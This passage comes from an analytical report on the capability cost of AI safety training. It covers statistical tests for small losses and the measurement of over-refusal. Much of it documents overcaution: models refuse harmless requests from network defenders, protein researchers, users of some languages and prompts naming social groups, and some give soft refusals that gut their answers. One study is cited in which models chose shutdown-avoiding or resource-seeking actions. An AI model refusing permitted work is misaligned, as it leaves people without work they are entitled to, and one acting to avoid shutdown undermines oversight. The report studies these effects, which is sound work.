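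Xie and colleagues propose instead that imitating safety examples pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning, because the examples usually come from another model or from people and read differently from what the model would write itself. DirectRefusal is an extreme case, since every example trains the model to think in one short sentence.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on growing numbers of DirectRefusal examples, up to 600. As its answers to mathematics problems drifted further from the original model's wording, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then kept the number of examples at 600 and had the model rewrite a growing share of them in its own words, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Accuracy with 600 unrewritten examples seems to have been 16.4% in the first experiment and 29.0% in the second, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though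 the trend is strong in both.

The two explanations are compatible. Unfamiliar text may require larger changes to the parameters, which disturb more of what the model has learned. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* adds that poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals and the benchmarks themselves can also contribute.

### Attempts to remove the loss

That paper's own remedy works directly on the interference. Every few steps, the method uses small sets of general questions to find the directions in which a change would affect the model's helpfulness or truthfulness. It then removes those directions from the safety update. If g is the update that safety training calls for and u is a protected direction of length 1, the model receives

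new update = g − (g · u) u

For instance, with g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the new update is (0, 4). This update still moves the model towards safety but should leave the protected ability unchanged. The mathematical guarantee holds only for very small steps and only for the abilities that the sample questions represent.

The researchers tested the projection method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Averaging the six general benchmarks in their results gives a tax of 5.1 points for Qwen after two rounds of ordinary safety training and 1.9 points with the projection. For Llama, the tax falls from 6.3 points to 1.4. Some of this recovery came with weaker safety. On one set of harmful requests, Llama's safety score was 59.4% after ordinary training and 45.8% with the projection. The method also lengthened a training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so it replaces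 part of the performance tax with a development tax.

The abstract reports a different number, an "average performance gain" of 42.74% for Qwen. This is the average percentage change across ten benchmarks, four of which measure safety. Recalculating it shows that the safety benchmarks added about 45.6 points and the six general ones subtracted 2.8. A single safety test, on which the score rose from 16.0% to 63.6%, accounts for almost 30 points. The paper advises readers to look at the individual results as well, and here they show a small capability loss that the large average gain obscures.

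The paper's formula uses the pre-trained model as its baseline, but its experiments use Qwen and Llama models that their developers had already post-trained. The results therefore measure only the capability lost through additional safety training, not any lost through the training those models had already received.

Xie and colleagues base a method called distribution-grounded refinement on their explanation. Before safety training, the model restates each training example's reasoning and answer in its own words. A filter restores the original text wherever the restatement is rambling or includes comments on the task. Ordinary training then follows.

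The 7-billion-parameter s1.1 averaged 57.8% on reasoning before safety training, 18.5% after plain DirectRefusal and 48.7% after the refined version. The 32-billion model averaged 68.4%, 47.0% and 60.1%. Refinement recovered more than half of the loss in both models but left them 8 or 9 points below their original scores. With STAR-1, a more carefully written safety dataset, plain training did less harm, and refinement raised the average only from 40.7% to 44.1%. Combining refined examples with a low-rank method worked best, scoring 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above the original model, and 98.7% on safety.

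Much of the usual safety training may be unnecessary. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for a thousand. If further examples mostly reduce capability, a developer could preserve more of it by stopping sooner. But the safety tests measure refusals, and a model can learn to refuse after ten examples without learning to recognise what is harmful. The same models refused many harmless questions, which a later section covers.

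*Alignment Pretraining* intervenes much earlier. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. The models then answered questions with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. A model trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with them. After identical post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

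*Alignment Pretraining* reports that the average score on seven capability benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points, which it calls a minimal safety tax. Some individual benchmarks fell further. In the version with synthetic documents throughout training, scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing would score 50%. Versions that received the documents only near the end of training did better on the science questions but lost 6 points on MMLU. Each training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

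None of these three studies tested its method with the large-scale reinforcement learning that developers now use to train models to reason, and none used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The gradient-projection study tested one kind of automated jailbreak but not attackers who adapt over a long conversation, and the pre-training study used only single questions with two options. *SAVeR$^2$* does use reinforcement learning. It first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that pass checks a program can carry out. Readers should ask the same questions about the baseline and the level of safety reached when assessing its claim to preserve general capability.

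### From small open models to frontier models

Nearly all public evidence on how much capability models lose from safety training comes from models far smaller than the ones companies sell. In the studies that Canale reviews, the loss tends to shrink as models get larger. RLHF, for example, reduced the capability of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion. If that trend continued at larger sizes, results from small models would overstate the loss in frontier models.

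The results for the reasoning models are less consistent. After plain DirectRefusal training, the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 lost much less than the 7-billion version on both mathematics tests they shared, but it lost more on GPQA (25 points versus 14). A larger model may have more ability in hard science to lose, and two sizes from one model family can't establish a trend.

Canale also gives a mathematical reason for caution, which is that the effort needed to keep a model safe may grow at different rates for different risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that one risk takes 100 × n^0.5 units of effort and another takes n^1.5, where n is the number of parameters in billions. Between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, the total rises from 101 units to about 348. Extending that trend to 1,000 billion predicts about 4,100 units, but the true total is nearly 35,000, because the second risk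 adds little to the total in small models but makes up most of it in large ones. Canale proves that extrapolating from small models underestimates the effort whenever it is a sum of such terms, but he makes no claim about whether frontier models behave this way.

Differences in training matter at least as much as model size. A frontier developer can mix safety examples with mathematics and programming, check the scores during training and correct a loss of capability before release. Academic teams mostly apply a short round of safety training to a finished model. Their experiments are good evidence that a loss can occur, that the training method affects it and that certain mechanisms are plausible, but they provide almost no basis for estimating how much capability a commercial model loses.

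An outsider can test how capable a released model is, but not how capable it would have been without safety training. The developer could show this by publishing the scores of a helpful-only version beside those of the released one. This should not be difficult, at least for Anthropic, which used a model without refusal training to write examples for its classifiers.

### The argument for a negative tax

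Some alignment researchers argue that safety work can make models more capable and that the field should look for such techniques. Their main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic. Developers adopted it largely because it also made the models better at conversation and ordinary tasks. GPT-4 is both safer and more useful than the base model OpenAI built it from. When a safety technique also improves performance, competition encourages developers to use it.

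Critics reply that RLHF trains a model both to answer questions, which makes it more useful and more dangerous, and to refuse some of them, which makes it safer and slightly less useful. The raw model has had neither kind of training, so anyone who compares it with the finished model credits safety training with gains that came from helpfulness training. If raters had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm, the finished model would probably be at least as capable. This is another case of the baseline problem, and on the available evidence the critics are right about refusals.

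Another objection to the before-and-after measure is that it ignores what else the money could have bought. Suppose a company spends $1 million on a safeguard and its model's score rises by 2 points, but spending the same amount on ordinary training would have raised it by 5. The before-and-after measure gives a tax of −2 points. Measured against the best alternative use of the money, the tax is 3 points, so a company that cares only about capability would still skip the safeguard.

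Defenders of the negative tax answer that some alignment techniques may be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. The InstructGPT result supports them, since a modest amount of RLHF improved the model for OpenAI's customers in 2022 more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But this shows only that RLHF was a better use of money than a larger model. To answer the objection for safety in particular, researchers would have to compare RLHF with an equally expensive round of training aimed at helpfulness alone. The defenders also accept that a technique with a negative tax doesn't eliminate every trade-off, and that a dangerous system could remain easier to build than a safe one even if safety research often improves capability.

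Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is about a particular safety goal. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for adjusting how strongly a model is aligned. Increasing the strength on Qwen2.5-7B raised its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 56.4% to 61.1%. It also lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.2% to 65.5%. With Llama3.1-8B, truthfulness rose more and the mathematics score fell by only about 2 points.

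Some safety goals overlap with usefulness because users also want models to answer truthfully, follow instructions, understand what they mean and write code without hidden faults. For goals like these, it is believable that safety training doesn't reduce performance, or even improves it, and the effort needed may not grow much with model size. In Canale's tests on Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the computing needed to correct false answers stayed nearly constant.

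Training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces its capability on purpose. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but declines to is less capable at that task. The same is true of a model that passes up a shortcut because it would involve deceiving its operators. Better training methods cannot eliminate these losses, though society may be glad to accept them.

The fall in mathematics scores belongs to neither group. A model doesn't need to be worse at algebra to refuse to help with weapons, so this part of the tax is a side effect. The experiments with low-rank training and refined examples suggest that developers can remove much or all of it. A claim that safety training left unrelated skills intact is therefore plausible, but it still requires a comparison with the same model before that training.

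## Telling no loss from no loss detected

A safeguarded model and its baseline almost never get exactly the same score on a benchmark, even if the safeguard doesn't reduce performance. Statisticians call a difference in scores significant if two equally good systems would differ by at least that much less than 5% of the time. A test can show "no significant difference" either because there is no loss or because it had too few questions to detect one, but developers often treat this result as evidence that a safeguard doesn't reduce performance.

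Medical researchers, who have used these methods for longer, make the same mistake. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* reviewed 16 studies of remote care. Seven tested for a difference, found no significant one, and concluded that the remote service was no worse.

### What a small test can detect

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. Suppose a model scores about 90% on it, both with and without a safeguard. Different questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

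standard error of one score = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.9 and n = 198, it is 2.1 points. The standard error of the difference between two separate runs is √2 times as large, or 3.0 points.

A 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. In this example the margin is about 6 points, so two identical scores are compatible with a loss of almost 6 points.

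Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a loss that really exists. For a test that looks only for losses and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm,

power = Φ(true loss ÷ standard error − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean. For a true loss of 3 points, the power is Φ(−0.65), or 26%. The developer would miss the loss about three times out of four. Raising the power to 80% would take about 1,240 questions.

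### Comparing answers question by question

This calculation treats the two runs as if they used different questions. In fact both versions answer the same 198, and they tend to fail on the same ones. A paired comparison makes use of this by looking only at the questions that exactly one version gets right. If b is the number that only the baseline gets right and c the number that only the safeguarded version gets right, then

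loss = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) ÷ n

Suppose the baseline answers 178 questions correctly and the safeguarded model 172, a loss of 3.0 points. Treating these scores as separate runs gives an interval from a gain of 3.3 points to a loss of 9.3. But if only the baseline is correct on seven questions and only the safeguarded model is correct on one, the paired interval runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a loss of 5.8. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers, also indicates a loss. It treats the eight disagreements as coin tosses, and if the safeguard had no effect, seven or more of them would favor the baseline only 3.5% of the time.

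Pairing helps less when the two versions disagree more. If their mistakes were unrelated, two models scoring 90% would disagree on 18% of questions, and pairing would not help at all. Some disagreement arises because models choose their words partly at random. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unmodified model twice on 40 difficult problems, and the two runs both succeeded or both failed on only 31. Running every question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise.

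Most of the recent research on detecting small losses concerns compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing, but the statistical problem is the same for a safeguard. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared a compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B with the original on 25,282 questions and found a loss of 0.79 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval from about −0.1 to 1.7 points, which includes zero. Pairing the two models' results on each question gives an interval from 0.4 to 1.2 points, which excludes zero.

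With a larger Llama model and about 20,000 questions, the researchers detected a loss of 0.29 points. The evidence for this loss is weaker than the abstract's word "confidently" suggests, because they ran three tests and counted a loss if any of them was significant. The lowest of the three p-values (the probability of so large a drop by chance) was 0.025.

### The non-inferiority test

A test for a difference assumes that there is no loss until the data show one, so a developer who collects little data is likely to get the answer it wants. A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the loss is at least as large as the margin M, and the developer has to collect enough data to rule that out. The claim passes only if

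observed loss + 1.645 × standard error < M

The left side is the upper end of a 90% interval. A safeguard whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. Some researchers use a 95% interval, which is stricter. Either way, the whole interval has to lie on the acceptable side of the margin, as Cuzick and Sasieni (2022) explain in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*. An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin. No test can show that a loss is exactly zero, because that would take an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass* points out.

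The invented results below all use a margin of 2 points.

| Observed loss | Interval | Significant difference? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3.0 to 3.4 | No | Inconclusive |
| 0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 | No | Passes |
| 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Passes, with a small real loss |
| 4.0 | 2.5 to 5.5 | Yes | Fails |

A developer could report "no significant difference" for both of the first two rows, but only the second supports a claim of no meaningful loss. The third row shows that a real loss can be small enough to accept.

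The number of questions needed follows from the same formula. For an 80% chance that a safeguard with no cost at all will pass,

n ≈ 6.2 × v ÷ M²

In a paired test, v is the share of questions on which the two versions disagree. With separate runs, v is 2 × p × (1 − p), and n is the number of questions in each run. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) estimated v from 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one benchmark or part of one. The typical disagreement was 4.8% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU. Testing for a 2-point margin therefore takes about 749 questions on GPQA and 2,164 on MMLU, even though GPQA is the harder test. Singh presents these as the sample sizes for an equivalence test with 80% power. They are correct for a non-inferiority test, but an equivalence test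 has to rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction, so it would have only about 60% power with the same number of questions.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, too few for a 2-point margin even with a paired test. With a 3-point margin, if the two versions disagree on 4.8% of questions, a safeguard that causes no performance loss would pass 61% of the time in a paired test and 26% of the time with separate runs. Safety training may change more answers than compression does, so an assessor should measure how often the two versions being compared disagree.

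Developers rarely report results in this form. Singh examined 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged, and none stated a margin in advance. Of the 11 that gave enough information to assess, only one used too few questions to test a 2-point margin, so the usual fault was the missing margin, not a lack of data. But about 71% of the 1,707 comparisons neither passed an equivalence test at 2 points nor showed a significant difference, so they support no conclusion either way.

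The margin is a judgement about what matters, and *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* notes that patients and doctors may each choose a different one. Users of a model may too. Researchers should set the margin before the test, because afterwards they can choose one that gives the verdict they prefer. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports that its 3-point margin was "chosen after seeing the data", and that its verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. With the 3-point margin, two of the four compressed models tested narrowly missed the 5% threshold for non-inferiority, with p-values of 0.051, and a slightly wider margin would have let them pass.

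### The 0.38-point rise in refusals

The rise in refusals from Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, its filters against requests for weapons information, shows how much the design of a test matters. Anthropic announced that the 0.38-point increase "was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations". The sample came from both free and paying users of Claude.ai, according to Sharma and colleagues.

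If Claude refused 1% of 5,000 conversations without the classifiers and 1.38% of a separate 5,000 with them, the standard error of the difference would be 0.22 percentage points. The 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to +0.81. Because it includes zero, the increase would not be statistically significant, as Anthropic said. The same would be true of any starting rate above about 0.8%.

But the paper describes a single set of 5,000 conversations. In its separate test on chemistry questions, the researchers ran the classifiers on Claude's existing answers and counted the additional blocks. If they did the same here, the classifiers could only add refusals. The 0.38 points would be 19 conversations that Claude had answered and the filter blocked, with none going the other way. If blocks and rescues were equally likely, all 19 would be blocks only about once in 524,000 tries. The increase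 would then be real, with an interval from about 0.23 to 0.59 points. (This interval comes from an exact calculation, because the usual approximation is poor for so few events.)

Neither reading supports a claim that the filter adds no refusals. The upper limits for a one-sided 5% test are 0.74 points with separate samples and 0.56 with the same conversations. Both would fail a margin of half a point, the limit Anthropic had set for longer WildChat conversations when tuning the filter. A buyer willing to accept an increase of 0.75 points could conclude from either reading that the filter is acceptable.

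A stricter margin needs far more data. To show that refusals rise by less than 0.1 points from a base of 1%, the formula gives

n ≈ 6.2 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 122,000

conversations in each group, for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. That assumes the filter adds no refusals at all. If it really adds 0.05 points, only half the margin is left and each group needs about 500,000.

Counting the filter's own blocks on a single set of conversations requires far fewer conversations. About 20,000 would be enough to show that a filter with a true block rate of 0.05% blocks less than 0.1%. If the filter blocked nothing, 3,000 would be enough. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a count of this kind from a shadow deployment. It covered a month of traffic from a large commercial service, so chance should hardly affect its figure of 0.05%. The more important uncertainty is whether Anthropic's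 average traffic resembles the buyer's.

All these calculations assume that the conversations are independent. A chemist who meets one refusal will probably meet others, so 100 conversations from one chemist contain less information than 100 from different people. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A standard error that is 50% too small makes the interval half as wide as it should be. Treating all of one user's conversations as a single unit corrects for the dependence between them.

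### Losses that the test does not reveal

A claim can pass a non-inferiority test and still be misleading if the benchmark is unsuitable. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are so close together, often near the maximum, that it barely distinguishes them. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 to be highly saturated.

Suppose 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are so easy that both versions always get them right, and a safeguard lowers the score on the other 100 by 10 points. The total score falls by only 1 point. If both versions instead score 99% overall, the confidence interval for the difference extends less than 1 point either side of zero, even with separate runs. The claim of no loss then passes a 1-point margin, although almost none of the questions are hard enough to reveal a loss. Adding more questions of the same kind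 would narrow the interval, but the test would still be too easy to reveal a loss.

Tests that are too hard have the same problem. Kübler and colleagues left out a mathematics test for their largest model because a formatting mismatch put even the original's score near zero, where it could hardly fall further. They also propose removing questions whose results never change. They ran one model ten times, with some randomness added, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 5,604 of the 12,032 questions had the same result every time. Removing these nearly halved the test but kept more than 85% of the questions on which two compressed versions differed from the original. Losses look larger on the shortened test, so the margin has to be larger too.

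An average can hide a loss on one kind of task if performance on others holds steady or improves. Kaplan had a language model rate another model's answers on a seven-point scale. Skipping some of the tested model's layers lowered the rating by 0.7 points for English prose but by 2.5 for multi-step problems, and reduced the number of mathematics problems that model solved from 19 of 27 to 6. Kaplan tested ways of running models more efficiently, but he argues that the same method would work for safety filters. The method includes a useful check, comparing the unmodified model with itself to confirm that the measured difference is close to zero.

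Assessors should therefore test each important kind of task separately. But if they look for significant losses on 20 tasks, they can expect about one false alarm. The usual correction is to demand stronger evidence for each comparison. When Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied such a correction to a ranking of nine models on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were no longer significant. The correction is sensible for someone claiming that one model beats another, but it also makes losses harder to detect, which helps a developer who hopes to find none. Requiring every task to pass its own non-inferiority test avoids this problem.

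A model's score can stay the same even when its answers change. In Singh's collection, 145 comparisons had exactly the same score before and after compression, but in 128 of them the two versions got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question section of MMLU, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others, which would leave a customer who relied on the lost answers worse off.

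Kübler and colleagues reject an earlier proposal to treat a high rate of changed results as a sign of damage. When they reran the same model with the same command, 1.3% of results changed, and harmless changes of hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Two of their compressed models had almost the same rate of changed results, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.3 points, while the second lost 0.79 points. A high rate is therefore a reason to check which answers changed, but it doesn't show that the model got worse.

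Choosing which results to report can also make a real loss look like zero. Suppose a safeguard lowers the true score by 2 points on each of 20 benchmarks, and the standard error of each measured loss is also 2 points. By chance, about three of the 20 will show no loss or a gain. A developer that picks its benchmarks after seeing the results can publish only those three without misreporting any number. Developers can choose scoring rules in the same way. In Singh's test, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text raised its GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%. To guard against this, developers can publish the benchmarks, scoring rules and margins before the test, then report every result along with the individual answers, so that outsiders can repeat the paired comparison.

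## Counting refusals and finding who bears them

Ordinary benchmarks rarely detect over-refusal because they contain few requests that look dangerous but are harmless. A nurse's question about the lethal dose of a common drug can trigger a safety filter, but an algebra problem won't. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a random sample of natural prompts produces very few refusals. A developer can therefore test thousands of ordinary questions, find no loss in performance, and miss the refusals entirely.

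Safeguards sometimes block benchmark questions, and the effect on the reported score depends on how blocked questions are counted. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test that hides its puzzles in stories, reports that a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1. On the 14 puzzles that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Dropping the blocked puzzles would give a nearly perfect score, while counting them as wrong would give about 2%. An assessor should ask for the number of blocks separately.

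### Tests of over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 questions that sound dangerous but are safe, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also includes 200 unsafe questions, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

Some of the test results compare a model with and without a safeguard. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model fully or partly refused 1.6% of the safe questions. With a standing instruction to behave safely, it refused 18.8%, an increase of about 17 percentage points. Refusals were also concentrated on certain topics. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions overall, but 52% of those about the private details of fictional characters.

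Cui and colleagues automated the writing of test prompts. An open model with few restrictions wrote harmful requests, then rewrote each as five that should be harmless but might still provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe, leaving 80,000. In the researchers' worked example, about 1.8% of the approved requests are still harmful, so a model that refuses 1% of them may be refusing only harmful ones. The researchers also collected a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused. Refusal rates on this set are therefore much higher than most users would experience, and are mainly useful for comparing versions of a model.

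XSTest is now largely too easy for leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts. The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts on FalseReject, a test from 2025. A developer who published only the XSTest result could therefore call over-refusal a solved problem.

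A buyer in a specialised field learns more from a test in that field. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. Within each set, only the target changes, for example from a human protein to one from tuberculosis bacteria to a bacterial toxin. Differences in refusal rates within a set therefore reflect the target rather than the type of task. Refusal rates among the 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

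The researchers also scored each model by its refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus its rate on the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. The score counts every refusal on a dangerous target as correct, but those tasks came with a legitimate research purpose, so a laboratory that develops antitoxins would count the same refusals as losses.

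The evidence is mixed on whether safer models must refuse more harmless requests. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful answers across 21 open models. The two studies measure safety differently. A model that answers a harmful request harmlessly instead of refusing it does well in the second study but not in the first.

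Individual models show that the trade-off is not fixed. Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of harmful ones.

### What counts as a refusal

Many responses fall between an answer and a refusal. A model may answer a narrower question, leave out the useful part or surround the answer with warnings. Weidener and colleagues sorted responses into five classes, and the number of refusals depends on which of those classes are included.

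| Response | Share of all responses | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Indirect refusal, such as changing the task | 1.1% | 30.2% |
| Empty, cut short or off the topic | 1.3% | 31.5% |
| Partial answer, with caveats and gaps | 15.8% | 47.3% |
| Full answer | 52.8% | 100% |

The same responses give a refusal rate of 30.2% or 47.3%, depending on what counts as a refusal. The rule varies even within the paper. The total in the methods section includes direct refusals and empty responses, while the total in the results includes direct and indirect refusals. The two totals happen to be almost equal. Before comparing two published rates, an assessor has to check that both use the same rule.

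Searching responses for phrases such as "I can't help" is easy but unreliable. Jordan found that it misses some refusals and counts some answers as refusals. Cui and colleagues had earlier found that its results for two older models were within about 2 points of GPT-4's judgement, so its accuracy may depend on how openly a model refuses.

*DeflectBench* (2026) separately counts "soft refusals", meaning answers whose disclaimers undercut their substance. About a quarter of Claude's outputs were soft refusals, while the other three models nearly always refused openly or complied. The test requests are for deliberately fallacious arguments, so some reluctance may be reasonable, but the same method would work for harmless requests.

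Some weakened answers contain no warning but leave out useful detail. To find them, an assessor needs the baseline's answer to the same request and a judge who compares the two without knowing which is which.

### From requests to sessions

If a filter blocks each request with probability p, independently of the others, the share of sessions with at least one block is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of requests in a session. With p = 0.05%, about 2.5% of 50-request sessions and 4.9% of 100-request sessions meet a block. The session figure matters most for automated work, because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step can end the whole job.

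The result changes when blocks cluster among certain users. Suppose that all the blocks fall on 1% of users, who send as many requests as everyone else and have 5% of them blocked. The average is still 0.05%, but the sessions look very different:

| 50-request sessions with a block | Blocks spread evenly | Blocks confined to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| The affected 1% | 2.5% | 92% |
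| Everyone else | 2.5% | 0% |

When blocks are concentrated among a few users, fewer sessions contain one, so the developer's average looks better even though the product is almost unusable for those users. For example, Anthropic's statement that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no handover to the older model could still be true if one user in 25 had a handover in every session.

Blocks cluster partly because filters react to subject and wording. In *EnigmaForge*, Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in formal notation but accepted some of those in prose. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports near-total refusal on a set of rare-disease cases. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from people who defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones.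 They also refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means making a system harder to attack.

References to a social group can have the same effect. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people, about twice its overall rate on harmless prompts. An older Llama model refused to respond when a user said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

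### Differences between languages

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026) compares how much performance four open models lose through safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. It tests Gemma-3-27B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, comparing each with a copy that has had its refusal behaviour removed.

The researchers took 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench's hard set, translated them and had both versions of the model answer. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer in each pair was more helpful, twice, with the order reversed the second time. The study's "Safety Cost" is the copy's win rate, so 50% means the two versions were equally helpful. The table gives the Safety Cost in English and, for the other languages, the difference from English in percentage points.

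| Language | Gemma-3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (cost) | 17.5% | 28.4% | 50.1% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | +16.1 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +20.1 | +11.6 | +1.8 | −10.4 |
| Arabic | +19.3 | +12.9 | +4.6 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +20.1 | +12.2 | +3.8 | −13.6 |
| Thai | +21.1 | +12.5 | −1.2 | −12.4 |

With 300 prompts per language, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly 8 points. Gemma-3's gaps are far larger, as are Qwen2.5's except for Chinese. Llama-3.3 shows no clear gap, and in Qwen3 English users are the worst affected. The abstract's claim that non-English users are "consistently" worse affected therefore fits two of the four models.

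The judge preferred the safety-trained Gemma-3 to its copy in all six languages, with the copy winning less than 40% of the comparisons in each. Users of other languages got a smaller advantage from the safety-trained model than English speakers did. That is unequal treatment, but it doesn't show that safety training made the answers worse.

Open refusals accounted for most of the difference between languages on the hard set, but little of it on the other two tests. Where both versions answered, the judge's preference depended mainly on how much practical information an answer contained. Some of this was due to length. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the average gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

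### Is the copy a fair baseline?

A copy with its refusals removed is a useful baseline because it has nearly the same knowledge and language skills as the original, and outsiders can obtain it, whereas they usually can't obtain a developer's helpful-only version. It shows what the product would do if it stopped refusing, but the model the developer would have built without safety training may behave differently. If that training erased some knowledge, both the original and the copy lack it, and comparing them can't detect the loss. Removing the refusals can also damage the copy. On general multilingual tests in English, the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 copies each scored 2.5 points below the originals. Both problems make safety training appear to reduce performance less than it does.

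The damage affects a comparison between languages only if it differs between them. Qwen2.5's copy lost less in the other languages than in English, which could exaggerate the gap. To check, the researchers repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions. Qwen2.5's average gap disappeared and Gemma-3's fell to 6.2 points, so most of the difference arises on requests that look sensitive. Chinese on Qwen2.5 is an exception, as its gap was larger on ordinary instructions than on sensitive ones.

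The result for Llama-3.3 is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the attempt to remove its refusals barely worked. On XSTest in English, the original refused 7% of prompts and the modified copy refused 8%. One would expect a result near 50% in every language from two versions that behave so similarly.

The researchers attribute Qwen3's small performance loss outside English to safety mechanisms that fail to engage there. Their figures give this limited support. In English, the original gave 72 points fewer unsafe answers than the copy, and in the other languages it gave 65 to 72 points fewer.

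They also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model themselves, each on 80,000 examples. In one version, 20,000 of these concerned safety, and in the other, those 20,000 were general instructions. The second version is a fairer baseline because it shows what the same amount of training could achieve without safety examples. It won 57.9% of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages. This agrees with the result for the larger Qwen3 and gives some reason to trust the copies, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment on Gemma-3 or Qwen2.5, the models with the gap that the paper emphasises. All the safety examples were in English, which may be why the loss in performance appeared in English.

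### How to report the cost by group

For each subject the safeguard forbids, an assessor should start by listing the people whose legitimate work is closest to it. For a chemical weapons filter, the list might include toxicologists, pesticide chemists and emergency planners. People who do the same work in another language may need a separate entry.

The next step is to collect real requests from each group, with permission and with private details removed. Whole sessions are better than single questions because they show whether a block ended the work. The test should also use the customer's standing instructions to the model. When Weidener and colleagues varied such instructions on five models, refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the others.

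Evaluators should send each request several times to the product and, if the developer will provide it, to the baseline. A specialist in the field should confirm that the request is harmless, then grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

A standard correction allows for the similarity of requests from the same person:

effective number of requests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

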